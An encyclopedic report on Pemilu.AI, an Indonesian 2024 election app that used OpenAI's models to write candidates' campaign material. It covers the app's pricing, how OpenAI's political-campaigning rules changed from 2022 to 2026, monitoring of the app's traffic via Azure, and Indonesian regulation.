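# Pemilu.AI: an Indonesian campaign-writing app built on OpenAI models, 2024

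## The app, its makers and how it worked

Pemilu.AI (*pemilu* is Indonesian for "general election") was a paid web platform that wrote campaign material for candidates in Indonesia's general elections of 14 February 2024. Candidates told the platform what they stood for and how they wanted to come across, and it gave them speeches, slogans, social media posts and strategic advice for their districts. It generated the text with OpenAI's large language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI's usage policies barred customers from building applications for political campaigning. Six days before the vote, Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024) reported a claim by the app's developer, the political consultant Yose Rizal, that 700 legislative candidates had bought its services.

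### The elections of February 2024

Indonesia elects its president and nearly all of its legislators on a single day. The General Elections Commission (KPU) had 204,807,222 people on the voter register for 2024. *Elections in Indonesia* (2024), a guide from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), lists the legislative seats to be filled as 580 in the national House of Representatives (DPR), 152 in the regional representative council (DPD), 2,372 in the provincial legislatures and 17,510 in the legislatures of regencies and cities. Provincial, regency and city legislatures are all called DPRD. A regency is a district-sized unit of local government, and its DPRD is in the lowest tier.

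The KPU's final list for the DPR had 9,917 candidates from 18 parties, as Databoks reported in *KPU sets 9917 candidates for DPR members in the 2024 election* (2023), and IFES counts another 668 for the DPD. Soeriaatmadja (2024), in *What you need to know about Indonesia’s legislative elections*, puts the number running for regional seats at about 250,000. In total, roughly 260,000 people were competing for some 20,600 seats, or about a dozen for each.

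The voting system gave many legislative candidates a reason to seek their own publicity. Parties nominate the candidates for the DPR and the DPRDs and win seats in proportion to their votes. But the lists are open, so voters can mark an individual name, and personal votes decide which of a party's candidates take its seats. A candidate for a regency legislature therefore competes with others on the same party's list as well as with other parties, usually with far fewer staff than a presidential campaign. Supporters of AI in the election told Reuters that it gave such candidates custom tools that only major contenders with larger budgets could otherwise afford.

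### The makers and the launch

Rizal introduced the platform to the press in Jakarta on 20 July 2023, nearly seven months before the vote and more than three months before the KPU settled its list of DPR candidates. He called it the "first generative AI technology-based campaign platform in the world", according to Tempo's *Artificial Intelligence-based Campaign Platform PEMILU.AI Launched for 2024 General Elections* (2023). Nobody seems to have checked whether it was the first, but the word "campaign" is notable given OpenAI's rules on campaigning.

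Pemilu.AI was launched by PoliticaWave, a political monitoring service from the agency Mediawave, whose business was tracking and analysing social media. Its partner was the Institute for Strategic Initiative. Rizal cited PoliticaWave's history when reporters asked about the safety of the data. He said he had already managed hundreds of clients, and that many parties had tried to break into PoliticaWave's server in its early days without success. That history also helps explain the product. The firm already collected what Indonesians were posting about politics, which was half of what Pemilu.AI needed, and OpenAI's models could supply the other half, the writing.

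The chief executive was Luky Djani (Tempo spells the name "Lucky"). Djani presented the platform as giving every contestant an equal chance and promised to sell to all sides, saying "We're not partial to anyone." Neither Djani nor Rizal is on record offering exclusivity in a district, so two rivals for the same seat could presumably both have subscribed and received speeches generated by the same models from the same local data.

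A Luky Djani at Universitas Pembangunan Nasional Veteran Jakarta took a much darker view of the technology in a conference abstract about the same election. In *When Artificial Intelligence meet Artificial Democracy*, Djani (2024) complains that campaigners adopted AI "without much debate" to present candidates in different styles, moving away from policy and constituents' needs. Djani warns that in a young democracy with strong patronage ties, the result could be an "artificial democracy". The abstract does not mention Pemilu.AI, and the author's name is the only link to the company. If this is the same person, the chief executive of the best-known product of this kind shared some of its critics' worries.

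### From district data to a finished speech

The process began with data about each electoral district. Djani told Tempo that the platform would analyse political, socio-economic and demographic data, along with social media and online news. Rizal also listed the prices of basic commodities, according to Indonesia Business Post's *Introducing Pemilu.AI, an artificial intelligence platform for legislative candidate to plan campaign* (2023). Including them is sensible, since the cost of rice or cooking oil can matter more to an Indonesian household than a party manifesto. Some of this information, such as a district's age structure, changes slowly. News and social media change quickly, so the platform collected them with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content.

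Candidates then entered their personal data into the platform, listed their political priorities and chose how they wished to appear. Rizal told Reuters that the qualities his customers most wanted were "humble" and "religious".

The app then used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the text. These general-purpose models take in a passage of text, usually an instruction with some background material, and produce a passage in reply. Another company's software can use them through an API, a paid connection that carries the request to the model and returns the answer. An app of this sort normally turns the customer's choices and the relevant data into a written instruction behind the scenes, so the customer sees only a form and a result. This matches Juniarto's *AI in the 2024 Indonesian election* (2024), an opinion piece for The Jakarta Post, which says that politicians could generate content to suit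 their needs with a single click.

Pemilu.AI profiled a candidate's district, showed where their target voters were, and recommended strategy, activities and communities to approach based on the most pressing local issue. It also suggested online news from the district to read. The app wrote finished copy too, including slogans, speeches, social media captions, advertisements and text for campaign props.

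Both launch reports use the term microtargeting, which means choosing or wording a political message for a narrow group of voters based on data about them. It is hard to tell how narrow the groups were. Indonesia Business Post writes of "micro-targeted and personalized campaigns for each candidate", which are personalized to the candidate rather than the voter. Reuters describes speeches and posts for a constituency, and Tempo mentions communities within a district. None of the three describes messages to individual voters by name or a file on each voter, so the evidence supports only tailoring to places and communities.

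The last component was a tool for monitoring the activities of campaign staff and measuring how well their canvassing was going. Pemilu.AI called it *Tim sukses* ("success team"), the usual Indonesian term for a candidate's campaign staff.

In a hypothetical example, a schoolteacher called Sari is standing for a regency legislature in a rice-growing part of Central Java. She pays for the cheapest package and enters her details. She lists irrigation and the price of cooking oil as her priorities, and picks "humble" and "religious" for her image. The platform already holds the district's demographic and price data, and its crawler has found weeks of angry posts about a collapsed canal. Her district profile therefore puts the canal at the top of the local issues. It also identifies a few villages with likely supporters and recommends that she meet the farmers' groups there.

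Sari asks for a speech for the first of those meetings. The software sends the model an instruction, perhaps to write a modest five-minute speech for rice farmers, with a religious greeting, about the canal and cooking oil. A draft comes back within a minute. With small changes to the instruction, the model turns the same material into an Instagram caption, a banner slogan and an advertisement. Her volunteers then make the same points door to door, and the Tim Sukses tool shows her which villages they have covered. The canal, the wording of the instruction and the way the tool displays the visits are guesses, but the launch reports and Reuters describe the functions themselves.

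Those three accounts leave out much of how the app turned Sari's form into her speech. None explains which tasks went to GPT-4 and which to the older GPT-3.5, or whether the makers had trained either model further on Indonesian political text. Nor do they give the instructions the app sent to the model, or say how much of a candidate's personal data went with them. Djani told Tempo that the data came from legal sources, but the article does not list them. It is also unclear whether anyone at the company checked speeches for errors before customers received them.

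Microsoft hosted Pemilu.AI on Azure, its cloud service, which also sells access to OpenAI's models. The published descriptions do not make clear whether the app reached GPT-4 through Azure or through an account with OpenAI directly. The route would affect how much of the app's traffic OpenAI could have seen in its own records.

### Prices and the claim of 700 clients

The price depended on the office. The dollar figures below use the rate in IFES's guide, which equates Rp2.5 billion with about $161,000.

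| Office sought | Seats contested | List price | Approximate dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regency or city legislature (DPRD) | 17,510 | Rp29 million | $1,900 |
| Provincial legislature (DPRD) | 2,372 | Rp99 million | $6,400 |
| House of Representatives (DPR) | 580 | Rp149 million | $9,600 |
| Regional representative council (DPD) | 152 | Rp249 million | $16,000 |

Indonesia Business Post calls the charge a subscription, but Djani told Tempo that customers would pay once, not monthly. DPD candidates paid more than House candidates, even though the council is less powerful. A likely reason is that they campaign across a whole province, so the data has to cover a larger area. They also stand without a party, so they need outside help more.

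*Masa Depan Demokrasi Indonesia* (Ayu and Puspasari, 2024), an Indonesian journal article on AI in elections, describes Pemilu.AI as a platform for reducing the campaign costs of legislative candidates, but its source for that description is Pemilu.AI itself. At Rp29 million, the app might well have been a bargain for candidates who would otherwise have hired a consultant and a copywriter, but it was an extra expense for those who would have hired nobody.

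Rizal's figure of 700 clients also comes from the seller. Reuters could not confirm the sales, and its report names no customer. If all 700 had bought the cheapest package at the list price of Rp29 million, the revenue would have been Rp20.3 billion, or about $1.3 million at the early-2024 rate in IFES's guide. If all of them had been candidates for the DPR, the total would have been Rp104.3 billion, or about $6.7 million. The true figure could lie between the two, or below both, because neither calculation allows for discounts or free accounts. Nobody has published what the customers paid.

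Seven hundred is a small share of the legislative candidates, fewer than three in every thousand. A firm with contacts in Indonesian politics could plausibly have found that many buyers in the six and a half months between the launch and the interview. But the figure is unproven, and Rizal had good reason to quote a high number because he was planning to take the platform to India for its general election that spring.

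### Other AI tools in the election

Pemilu.AI served legislative candidates in an election in which all three presidential campaigns also used AI. Supporters of Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and eventual winner, spread a chubby-cheeked cartoon of him made with the image generator Midjourney. His volunteers had a separate, similarly named platform, PrabowoGibran.ai, which combined OpenAI technology with in-house software to track online sentiment and share AI art. Anies Baswedan's campaign ran a WhatsApp chatbot on OpenAI's technology, and Ganjar Pranowo's had a dashboard that used the same technology to predict talking points. Golkar, a party backing Prabowo, released deepfake videos in which the late ruler Suharto urged people to vote for its candidates. Nine senior campaign staffers told Reuters that many of the AI tools in the election ran on OpenAI's models.

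## OpenAI's campaigning rules and the features they covered

OpenAI already restricted political uses of its models when Pemilu.AI went on sale in July 2023. The restrictions are part of its published usage policies, and customers who break them can lose access. OpenAI rewrote the political clause several times between 2022 and 2026, and some of the app's work, such as drafting a speech, is banned under one version but not another.

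### The rule from 2022 to 2026

Goldmacher (2023) reported in *A Campaign Aide Didn’t Write That Email. A.I. Did* that one OpenAI list of prohibited uses in the autumn of 2022 included political campaigns, along with adult content, spam and hateful content. OpenAI's *Usage policies* of 15 February 2023 still disallowed "political campaigning or lobbying" without qualification. The ban applied to both companies building on the API and people using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

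In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval before launching their products. In November it also dropped the requirement to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Pemilu.AI could therefore launch without anyone at OpenAI having looked at it.

OpenAI narrowed the ban in March 2023, after an inquiry from The New York Times. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the Times that "political campaigns can use our tools for campaigning purposes" and that OpenAI was trying to stop "scaled use". The new rules prohibited generating high volumes of campaign materials. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, they also prohibited aiming those materials at specific demographics and building campaign chatbots. Semafor reported a further ban on building products for political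 campaigning or lobbying.

The Washington Post's *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads* (2023) gives examples of what OpenAI allowed and prohibited. A candidate could use ChatGPT to revise a draft stump speech, and a chatbot that encouraged people to vote was acceptable. A campaign could not use ChatGPT to write and email a different message to each of 100,000 voters, or to run a chatbot that represented the candidate.

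Under the March 2023 rules, Sari, the hypothetical schoolteacher running for a regency legislature, could have asked ChatGPT to improve her speech, but a company could not build a campaign product that did it for her. Rizal launched Pemilu.AI about four months later and called it a "campaign platform".

OpenAI's changelog omits this version, going straight from 15 February 2023 to 10 January 2024. That may be why Reuters described the campaigning ban as unveiled in January 2024. The rules were also confusing at the time. A user of OpenAI's forum pointed out, in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, that a separate policy on sharing and publication still disallowed content related to political campaigns. But the confusion was over how much OpenAI prohibited, and none of these texts permitted developers to sell a campaign product.

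The January 2024 version took effect 35 days before Indonesia voted. It prohibited "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying", as quoted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). The rule uses the word "including" to introduce campaign materials tailored to or aimed at particular demographic groups, so the ban covers campaigning in general, not only targeted material. Five days later, OpenAI (2024) confirmed in a blog post on that year's elections that it did not allow people to build applications for political campaigning and lobbying. That ban had already applied to companies like Rizal's for ten months.

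On 29 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its service-specific guidance with one set of policies for all its products. *Usage policies* (2025) has only a short entry on politics, which lists campaigning alongside lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", meaning efforts to discourage people from voting. It does not define campaigning, so a candidate could not tell from it whether polishing a speech in ChatGPT was still allowed.

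OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, has the same entry, but the words "political campaigning" now link to a definition. OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines the term as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that directly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, political party or ballot measure. The article also lists examples of permitted and prohibited work. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the permitted kind as "responsible, human-directed work".

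### The app's features under two versions

The verdicts below are the author's reading of the rules. OpenAI has not published a ruling on each feature, and Reuters compared the app with the January 2024 text without saying it broke the rules. The 2026 column shows how the same features would fare today.

| Feature | January 2024 rule | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Banned as campaign material | Probably allowed if a person edits and delivers them |
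| Slogans | Banned as campaign material | Brainstorming allowed; mass-produced copy banned |
| Captions and advertisements | Banned as campaign material | Banned when produced at scale |
| Messages tailored to a constituency | Banned, and close to the rule's own example | Banned as segmented messages, even after human review |
| Advice on whom to target | Probably banned as part of a campaign app | Banned if it matches messages to audiences; otherwise unclear |
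| Analysis of district data | Unclear alone; banned as part of a campaign app | Allowed, unless it profiles individuals |

OpenAI's January 2024 rule did not allow applications for political campaigning. Pemilu.AI was built to help candidates win, so the ban covered it even if individual features, such as the district profile, were harmless. The ban would apply even if the rule's example, which concerned demographic groups, did not. A speech for a whole district arguably falls outside that example because a constituency is a place and not a demographic group, but Pemilu.AI also used demographic data and recommended particular communities to approach.

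The 2026 definition is about the output, so it treats the app's features differently. Suppose Sari asks for a speech about the collapsed canal, edits the draft and reads it to a farmers' group. OpenAI now permits help with "remarks that will be delivered by a person", which seems to describe her case. She then has the software turn the speech into one set of posts for farmers and another for market traders. Those posts are segmented campaign messages, which remain forbidden even if she checks each one before posting.

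Advice on targeting is harder to classify. The help article forbids using the models to assess which voter or audience should receive which campaign message. Telling Sari to talk to rice farmers about irrigation comes close to that, but telling her that the canal is the most pressing issue in her district looks more like the trend analysis and internal research that OpenAI permits. Pemilu.AI put both kinds of advice in one package, so a version built for the current rules would have to separate them.

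Such a version might not need OpenAI's approval. The November 2026 policies require approval for services that let third parties use the models directly, but OpenAI exempts applications that only integrate a model to power their features. OpenAI can also exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions, case by case.

### Whether selling to hundreds of candidates is "scaled"

OpenAI does not specify how many messages a campaign must produce before its messaging counts as scaled. The Washington Post's example of 100,000 individual emails is an easy case, because a single campaign is sending voters a huge number of different messages. Pemilu.AI is a harder case, because each customer may have wanted only a few pieces of text, and the volume came from the company serving them all.

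The forum user raised almost exactly this problem in the spring of 2023, in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*. The user observed that most political fundraising emails in the United States come from firms that write for dozens of campaigns, and asked whether such a firm could use GPT or only the campaigns themselves could. The March 2023 ban on campaign products ruled out a company like Rizal's whatever the volume, but the question matters much more under the 2026 definition.

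If 700 candidates, the number Rizal claimed, had each ordered one speech, one slogan and ten captions, the app would have generated 8,400 pieces of campaign text, but only 12 per candidate. Whether that is mass production or ordinary drafting help depends on whether the text is counted by developer or by candidate.

The second way of counting fits the 2026 text better, at least for captions and advertisements. OpenAI applies its restrictions to all users, not only campaigns, and tells them to ask whether they have a workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content". Pemilu.AI was such a workflow, since it adapted copy to a candidate's details and local data. Whether the speeches count as scaled messaging is more arguable, because each was for one person to deliver to an audience.

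### Rizal's defence

Reuters put OpenAI's rules to Rizal, who replied that his app played no part "in the creation of political campaigns". He described it instead as a communications tool that helps candidates make decisions.

There is a reasonable case for this view. Sari decides to stand, chooses her priorities and the image she wants, decides where to speak and what to promise, and can throw away any draft she dislikes. The published descriptions don't show the app emailing voters, posting on its own or talking to the public through a chatbot. It did the work of a pollster and a speechwriter, and one can fairly say that those people advise a campaign without creating it. Malfacini had said publicly that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools for campaigning, and by 2026 OpenAI expressly permitted research, data analysis and help with speeches, which make up a good part of what Rizal was selling.

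The defence is much weaker against the rule's actual wording. OpenAI prohibited "engaging in" political campaigning and generating campaign materials, and neither phrase depends on who makes the final decisions. An advertisement that asks people to vote for Sari is campaign material even if she approved every word. Rizal's answer would better fit the rule of Anthropic, a rival AI developer. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* quotes that rule as "Do Not Create Political Campaigns or Interfere in Elections".

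Rizal's defence also conflicts with how the makers described their product. At the launch they offered advertisements, according to Tempo, and personalized campaigns, according to Indonesia Business Post. Launch publicity often exaggerates, but in the same Reuters report that carries his defence, Rizal described the app as using OpenAI's models to craft hyper-local campaign strategies and speeches. The defence holds for the district profiles and the recommended news, but not for finished campaign copy.

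### Personalized persuasion, the reason for the ban

When OpenAI banned campaign applications in January 2024, it wrote, "We’re still working to understand how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion," which means influencing people with messages tailored to them. The ban would remain until OpenAI knew more. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written in 2023 that one-to-one persuasion combined with high-quality generated media would be a powerful force.

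Politicians have always changed their speeches to suit the audience. The main worry about language models is that they make it easy to write a different message for every group, or even every voter. Such targeting also makes false claims harder to catch. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told The Washington Post that when an advertisement reaches a thousand people and nobody else, outsiders can't see it. Sari's rivals could attend a public speech in her district and challenge it, but they would have more trouble answering a private message they never saw.

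A tailored message is more dangerous than an ordinary one only if it persuades better, and early tests of AI-written political messages did not measure that. Semafor described an experiment in which Cornell University researchers sent over 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to more than 7,000 US state legislators, who were "only slightly less likely" to respond to the AI emails. The Democratic National Committee also tested fundraising messages. Goldmacher reported that, as often as not, the AI-generated copy drew as much engagement and as many donations as copy written entirely by people, or more.

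Both results indicate that a model could write competent political text, but neither isolates the effect of tailoring it to the reader. That would require showing some voters a message tailored to them and similar voters a good general message, then comparing how far each group's opinions moved. A legislator's reply is also a weak measure of persuasion, since legislators can answer politely without changing their position.

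Pemilu.AI's tailoring was far from one-to-one. Indonesia had about 11,700 registered voters for each regency or city seat in 2024, and each district elects several members, so a speech written for a district addresses a large local audience. If the danger lies in messages built around an individual's traits, the app posed little danger as its makers and Reuters described it. OpenAI's rule still covered the app because the company had chosen to ban the whole class of applications until it knew more.

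By 2026 OpenAI was giving a different reason for its limits, saying they give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason would still apply if tailored messages turned out to be no more effective than generic ones, since people might also need time to get used to large numbers of cheap generic messages.

### The argument for equal access

A ban on campaign apps hurts candidates with little money, as the app's supporters in Indonesia argued. Djani made the same argument when he promised every contestant an equal chance. In the United States, the Brennan Center's *Generative AI political advertising* describes generative AI tools as inexpensive and easy to use, reducing the need for large digital teams and helping campaigns without substantial resources compete. The Washington Post suggested that small campaigns could use them for outreach, quick polling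 and testing messages.

The argument is strong for candidates who would otherwise have no help. A first-time candidate for a regency legislature may never have written a speech or read a table of census data, while a party veteran can hire people who do both. A ban also applies only to people who use the restricted models. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist affiliated with Harvard, told the Post that the growing number of language models meant no single company's policies could govern them. Rich campaigns can more easily pay someone to set up another model, so OpenAI's rule might be hardest on the candidates who most need a ready-made product.

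Still, the ban took away less than this suggests, because the March 2023 rules already let candidates get help with a speech from ChatGPT without paying Rizal Rp29 million or more. Pemilu.AI added convenience and local data, which were useful, but only to candidates who could afford them. Because the company sold to all sides, a subscriber would also lose part of the advantage once a rival in the same district subscribed.

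The help may also have been fairly uniform. Savoy (2024), in *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?*, had two OpenAI models write 740 imitation State of the Union addresses. The imitations remained distinct from the presidents' own speeches, even when the prompt included the real address from the same year. "We" and related words made up 8.3% of the newer model's text, compared with 4.2% of the presidents'. These were American speeches in English, so the figures may not carry over to Indonesian. But hundreds of candidates asking the same two models to make them sound humble and religious could well have ended up sounding alike.

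The academic Luky Djani's warning about "artificial democracy" also bears on this argument, and there is now slightly more reason to think that he is Pemilu.AI's chief executive. He presented the paper at Kyoto University on 15 March 2024, a month after the vote. UIN Jakarta's *Special Seminar on the 2024 General Election in Indonesia* (2024) reports that he described political consultants using AI to shape legislative candidates' personas around their personalities and to choose campaign narratives from target and demographic data. This closely matches Pemilu.AI, but the report does not mention the company, so the identification is likely and not confirmed.

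In the paper's abstract, Djani calls for attention to how AI can "empower politically unequal and powerless constituencies". This is a different kind of equality from the one Pemilu.AI's chief executive promised at the launch. An app that gives Sari speeches as good as her richer opponent's makes the contest between them fairer, but the rice farmers benefit only if she also learns about the canal and does something about it once elected. The district profile, the feature that OpenAI's current rules most clearly allow, could help with that. The tailored advertisements, which the rules forbid, would mostly help her get the farmers' votes.

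## OpenAI's response, the cloud companies and Indonesian law

Reuters interviewed 26 people about AI in the Indonesian campaign, including political advisers, lobbyists, technology executives and artists who made AI images for politicians. They described campaigns and their suppliers testing the limits of the AI companies' rules. Reuters then contacted OpenAI about the political chatbots and tools it had identified as using the company's technology.

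OpenAI said it was investigating and that an initial review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in the election. It also said it was committed to transparency and to elevating accurate information. This reply appeared on 8 February 2024, in the same article in which Rizal said that Pemilu.AI ran on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

### How "no evidence" could fit Rizal's account

Taken at face value, the two statements contradict each other. Like Rizal, Anthony Leong, who coordinated Prabowo's volunteer platform, and Andi Widjajanto, an adviser to Ganjar, went on record, telling Reuters that their tools used OpenAI technology. Nine senior campaign staffers described similar use in more general terms. OpenAI has not publicly explained its reply, so every explanation here is an inference.

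OpenAI may have meant "used in the election" narrowly. Its staff could have looked only for deepfakes and false information about voting, and found none. The pledge about accurate information slightly supports this reading, and three election watchers told Reuters they had not seen AI spread falsehoods at scale. But the inquiry was about campaign tools, which OpenAI's rules covered even when all their output was true.

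The review may also have been too early to find much. OpenAI had stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022, so it may have had no up-to-date list of campaign products to search. Its staff would have had to match the name Pemilu.AI to whatever name was on the account, or find Indonesian campaign copy among a huge number of other requests. They could also have asked Rizal, who was telling reporters which models he used, but nothing in the article suggests that they did.

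A third possibility is that OpenAI could not see the traffic because Microsoft had sold the access. That might explain the reply as far as Pemilu.AI is concerned, but it would explain the whole reply only if the presidential campaigns' tools also used access bought from Microsoft.

Rizal's response to the question of OpenAI's rules suggests that the app did use OpenAI's models. He said that the app did not create campaigns, but he did not deny using the models, and a denial would have been a much better defence if it were true. He and the staffers could still have been wrong, or boasting, since a consultant has an obvious reason to mention a famous model.

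An early review with a limited view seems the likeliest explanation. Duffy (2024), in *AI in Context*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought it probable that OpenAI's picture of how people used its models did not match what they were doing. Duffy also doubted that any digital platform had ever enforced its policies equally around the world. (The commentary describes Rizal's app as one that Prabowo's campaign used, but Reuters did not report that.)

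### From the candidate to the model

When Sari, the hypothetical schoolteacher, asks Pemilu.AI for a speech, her request goes first to the app's software on rented Azure servers and then to a GPT model. The draft comes back the same way.

Pemilu.AI could have bought access to OpenAI's models in two ways. OpenAI runs the models itself and sells access through its API. Microsoft also runs them in Azure and sells access through the Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft hosted Pemilu.AI, but that does not settle which route the app took, because a company can rent servers from Microsoft and still buy model access from OpenAI. The route determines who could have stopped Sari's speech, though she would not notice the difference.

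| | Access bought from OpenAI | Access bought through Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use of the model | OpenAI's usage policies | Microsoft's code of conduct and product terms |
| Who monitors the text | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Who can cut off the model | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Who can cut off the app's servers | Microsoft | Microsoft |

Customers who bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure had to follow Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* and its Acceptable Use Policy. The code restricted the service to registered and approved business customers and required "meaningful human oversight" where appropriate. Microsoft has since adopted a single code for all customers of its AI services. If Pemilu.AI did buy through Azure, Microsoft must have approved the company as a customer, though not necessarily its campaign app. OpenAI required less vetting by then.

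OpenAI would have seen very little of this traffic. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, customers' prompts and the models' answers "are NOT available to OpenAI". Microsoft fully controls the service, which does not interact with ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum.

Microsoft does the monitoring instead. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023), published three weeks before Pemilu.AI's launch, reported that Microsoft stored prompts and answers for 30 days and that its employees reviewed the ones its systems flagged. On that schedule, on 8 February 2024 Microsoft would have had only the text from about 9 January onwards, which covers about one of the six and a half months the app had been on sale.

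Microsoft says in its current documentation that its staff also look for patterns of use that break the code of conduct. The company notifies customers of suspected abuse, and they must respond to avoid having their service interrupted. Some customers can apply to opt out of human review, although Microsoft says it may then detect abuse less accurately.

Rizal told Reuters that Pemilu.AI had worked closely with Microsoft to make sure its operations complied with regulations, but he did not say which ones. Indonesia had no binding rules on AI, so he may have meant data protection rules or Microsoft's own terms. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, said it does not comment on customer engagements. If Rizal's account is accurate, people at Microsoft knew about the app, which was of a kind that OpenAI prohibited. Microsoft did not say publicly whether its own terms allowed campaign apps.

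### Google, India and the outcome of the review

Rizal was also testing a version of Pemilu.AI on Google's AI, and he said Google's sales team had approached him. Google confirmed that Pemilu.AI had done preliminary work with its AI and had become a cloud customer. It also told Reuters that campaigns could use Bard, its chatbot, as long as they did not spread misinformation.

That gave Rizal a possible alternative if OpenAI closed his account. The software that collected district data and the form that candidates filled in did not depend on one company's model, although the instructions would have needed adjusting and the speeches might have got worse. Google's statement was about Bard, a chatbot for the public, so the terms for its cloud models may have been less permissive. Still, a sales team that sought out a campaign-writing company presumably did not see campaign writing as a problem.

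Rizal called the Indonesian vote "a warm up", since it came before elections in India, his next intended market, and the United States. His plan to expand to India gave OpenAI a reason to decide quickly, because any breach in Indonesia could soon have been repeated in a much larger electorate.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the result of its review. There also seems to be no public report that it closed a Pemilu.AI account or that the app went on sale in India. OpenAI could have closed an account without announcing it, and Rizal could have found Indian clients without telling the press, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that neither happened. OpenAI had already enforced its campaigning ban in January, when it banned the developer of an American candidate's chatbot.

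### Pilkada.AI

Pilkada.AI, a platform with a very similar name, went on sale for the November 2024 regional elections, usually called *Pilkada*, in which Indonesians chose governors, regents and mayors. VOI's *Add Features, Pilkada.AI Can Press The Cost Of The Campa* identifies the company behind it as PT Elektawave Tekno Strategi and the company's chief executive as Nadia Shabilla.

Pilkada.AI offered political mapping, strategic advice and an app for campaign teams, much as Pemilu.AI had. It also monitored what people were saying about a candidate and their rivals, and it could tally votes from photographs of polling-station result forms. Candidates could record one message, and the software would turn it into thousands of videos, each with a different constituent's name. The templates included invitations to vote and greetings for birthdays, weddings and circumcisions.

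The price ranged from Rp300 million to Rp1 billion (roughly $19,000 to $64,000 at the early-2024 rate), depending on the area and the office. The cheapest package cost about ten times as much as Pemilu.AI's. VOI repeats a claim that the platform could cut campaign costs by up to 40%, and cites a survey that put the cost of running for regent or mayor at Rp20–30 billion. A 40% saving would be Rp8–12 billion, far more than the subscription, but the article gives no example of a candidate who saved that much.

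The videos addressed voters individually, a step beyond the published descriptions of Pemilu.AI, which tailored its copy to places and communities. The personalization was still fairly shallow, since a birthday greeting with the voter's name in it does not change with the voter's opinions or worries. VOI does not name the models that Pilkada.AI used, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's rules applied to it.

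No public report seems to connect Elektawave with Mediawave, Rizal's agency, whose monitoring service is called PoliticaWave. VOI mentions neither Rizal nor Djani, and Tempo names Rizal as the founder of Pemilu.AI without mentioning Shabilla. The similar names could mean that the same people built both products, or "wave" could just be a popular suffix.

### Who in Indonesia could have set limits

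The election commission, the KPU, was the obvious body to regulate AI campaigning, but it declined to do so five weeks before Pemilu.AI's launch. Suhenda (2023), in *KPU won't regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies*, reported that the commission considered AI beyond its remit in the 2024 campaign. Candidates could use the technology as long as they broke no existing law. A speech from Pemilu.AI therefore had the same legal position as one from a human speechwriter. Using the software did not excuse illegal content, and Sari did not have to disclose how she had written a legal speech.

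Blavatnik School of Government's *Indonesia* (2026), a survey of AI and the country's justice system, describes a 2023 ministerial circular setting out nine ethical values, such as transparency and accountability, for businesses to follow when they use AI. The circular would seem to cover a company selling AI-written speeches, but it carries no penalties. As of July 2026, Indonesia had no comprehensive, binding rules on AI.

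The Personal Data Protection Law has more force. It requires a valid legal reason, such as consent, for handling someone's personal data, and serious violations can lead to criminal penalties. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, it took effect in October 2024, eight months after the general election and just before the regional ones. The law limits the data an app can use but does not address whether software may write campaign copy. It would matter more for Pilkada.AI, which needed voters' names and perhaps their birthdays, than for an app working from district statistics. Shabilla said that Pilkada.AI had a data protection officer and complied with the law.

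In January 2025 Indonesia's Constitutional Court set the first clear limit on AI in campaigns, but it applied only to pictures. Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer who brought the case as a voter, had objected that candidates could alter their photos and voices with AI as much as they liked. The Court ruled that candidates must use original, recent photos or images of themselves that have not been "excessively" manipulated with AI. It reasoned that false information makes it harder for voters to choose well, and that the constitution guarantees them truthful information, according to the Court's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025).

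That reasoning could apply to a misleading speech as easily as to a misleading photograph, but the order does not mention text. The Court also refused to add a rule on AI-altered voices and images to the law's list of campaign materials. Putra had suggested requiring at least a clearly readable label. The judges said that this would mean writing new law, and that legislators could consider it when they revised the election law. Even the full request would not have covered Pemilu.AI's main product, because it dealt with candidates' ballot numbers, images and voices, not their words.

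In July 2025, Amalia (2025) wrote in *Why governing algorithmic politics in electoral law matters* that political consultants were using AI to process voter data and tailor campaign materials, while the revision of the electoral law had not yet entered the national legislative programme. That November, Hadi and Gandryani (2025) wrote in the House's law journal that no rule specifically governed AI in elections. They proposed regulations that the KPU and Bawaslu, the election supervisor, could use as a basis for technical rules and ethical guidelines.

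By October 2026, a working committee of the DPR, the national House, had put AI on its agenda for the new election bill, according to Republika's *Panja RUU Pemilu Soroti Intervensi AI dalam Pemilu* (2026). *Panja RUU Pemilu Bahas 10 Isu Strategis, Termasuk Penggunaan AI* (Anugrahadi, 2026) lists it as one of ten strategic issues. The committee aims to finish a draft by the end of December 2026. *Komisi II DPR* (Utama, 2026) gives the end of March 2027 as the latest target for passing the law. Its source for the timetable is Ahmad Doli Kurnia, a committee member from Golkar, the party that released the Suharto deepfakes. The committee therefore includes members of parties that have used these tools and may want to use them again.

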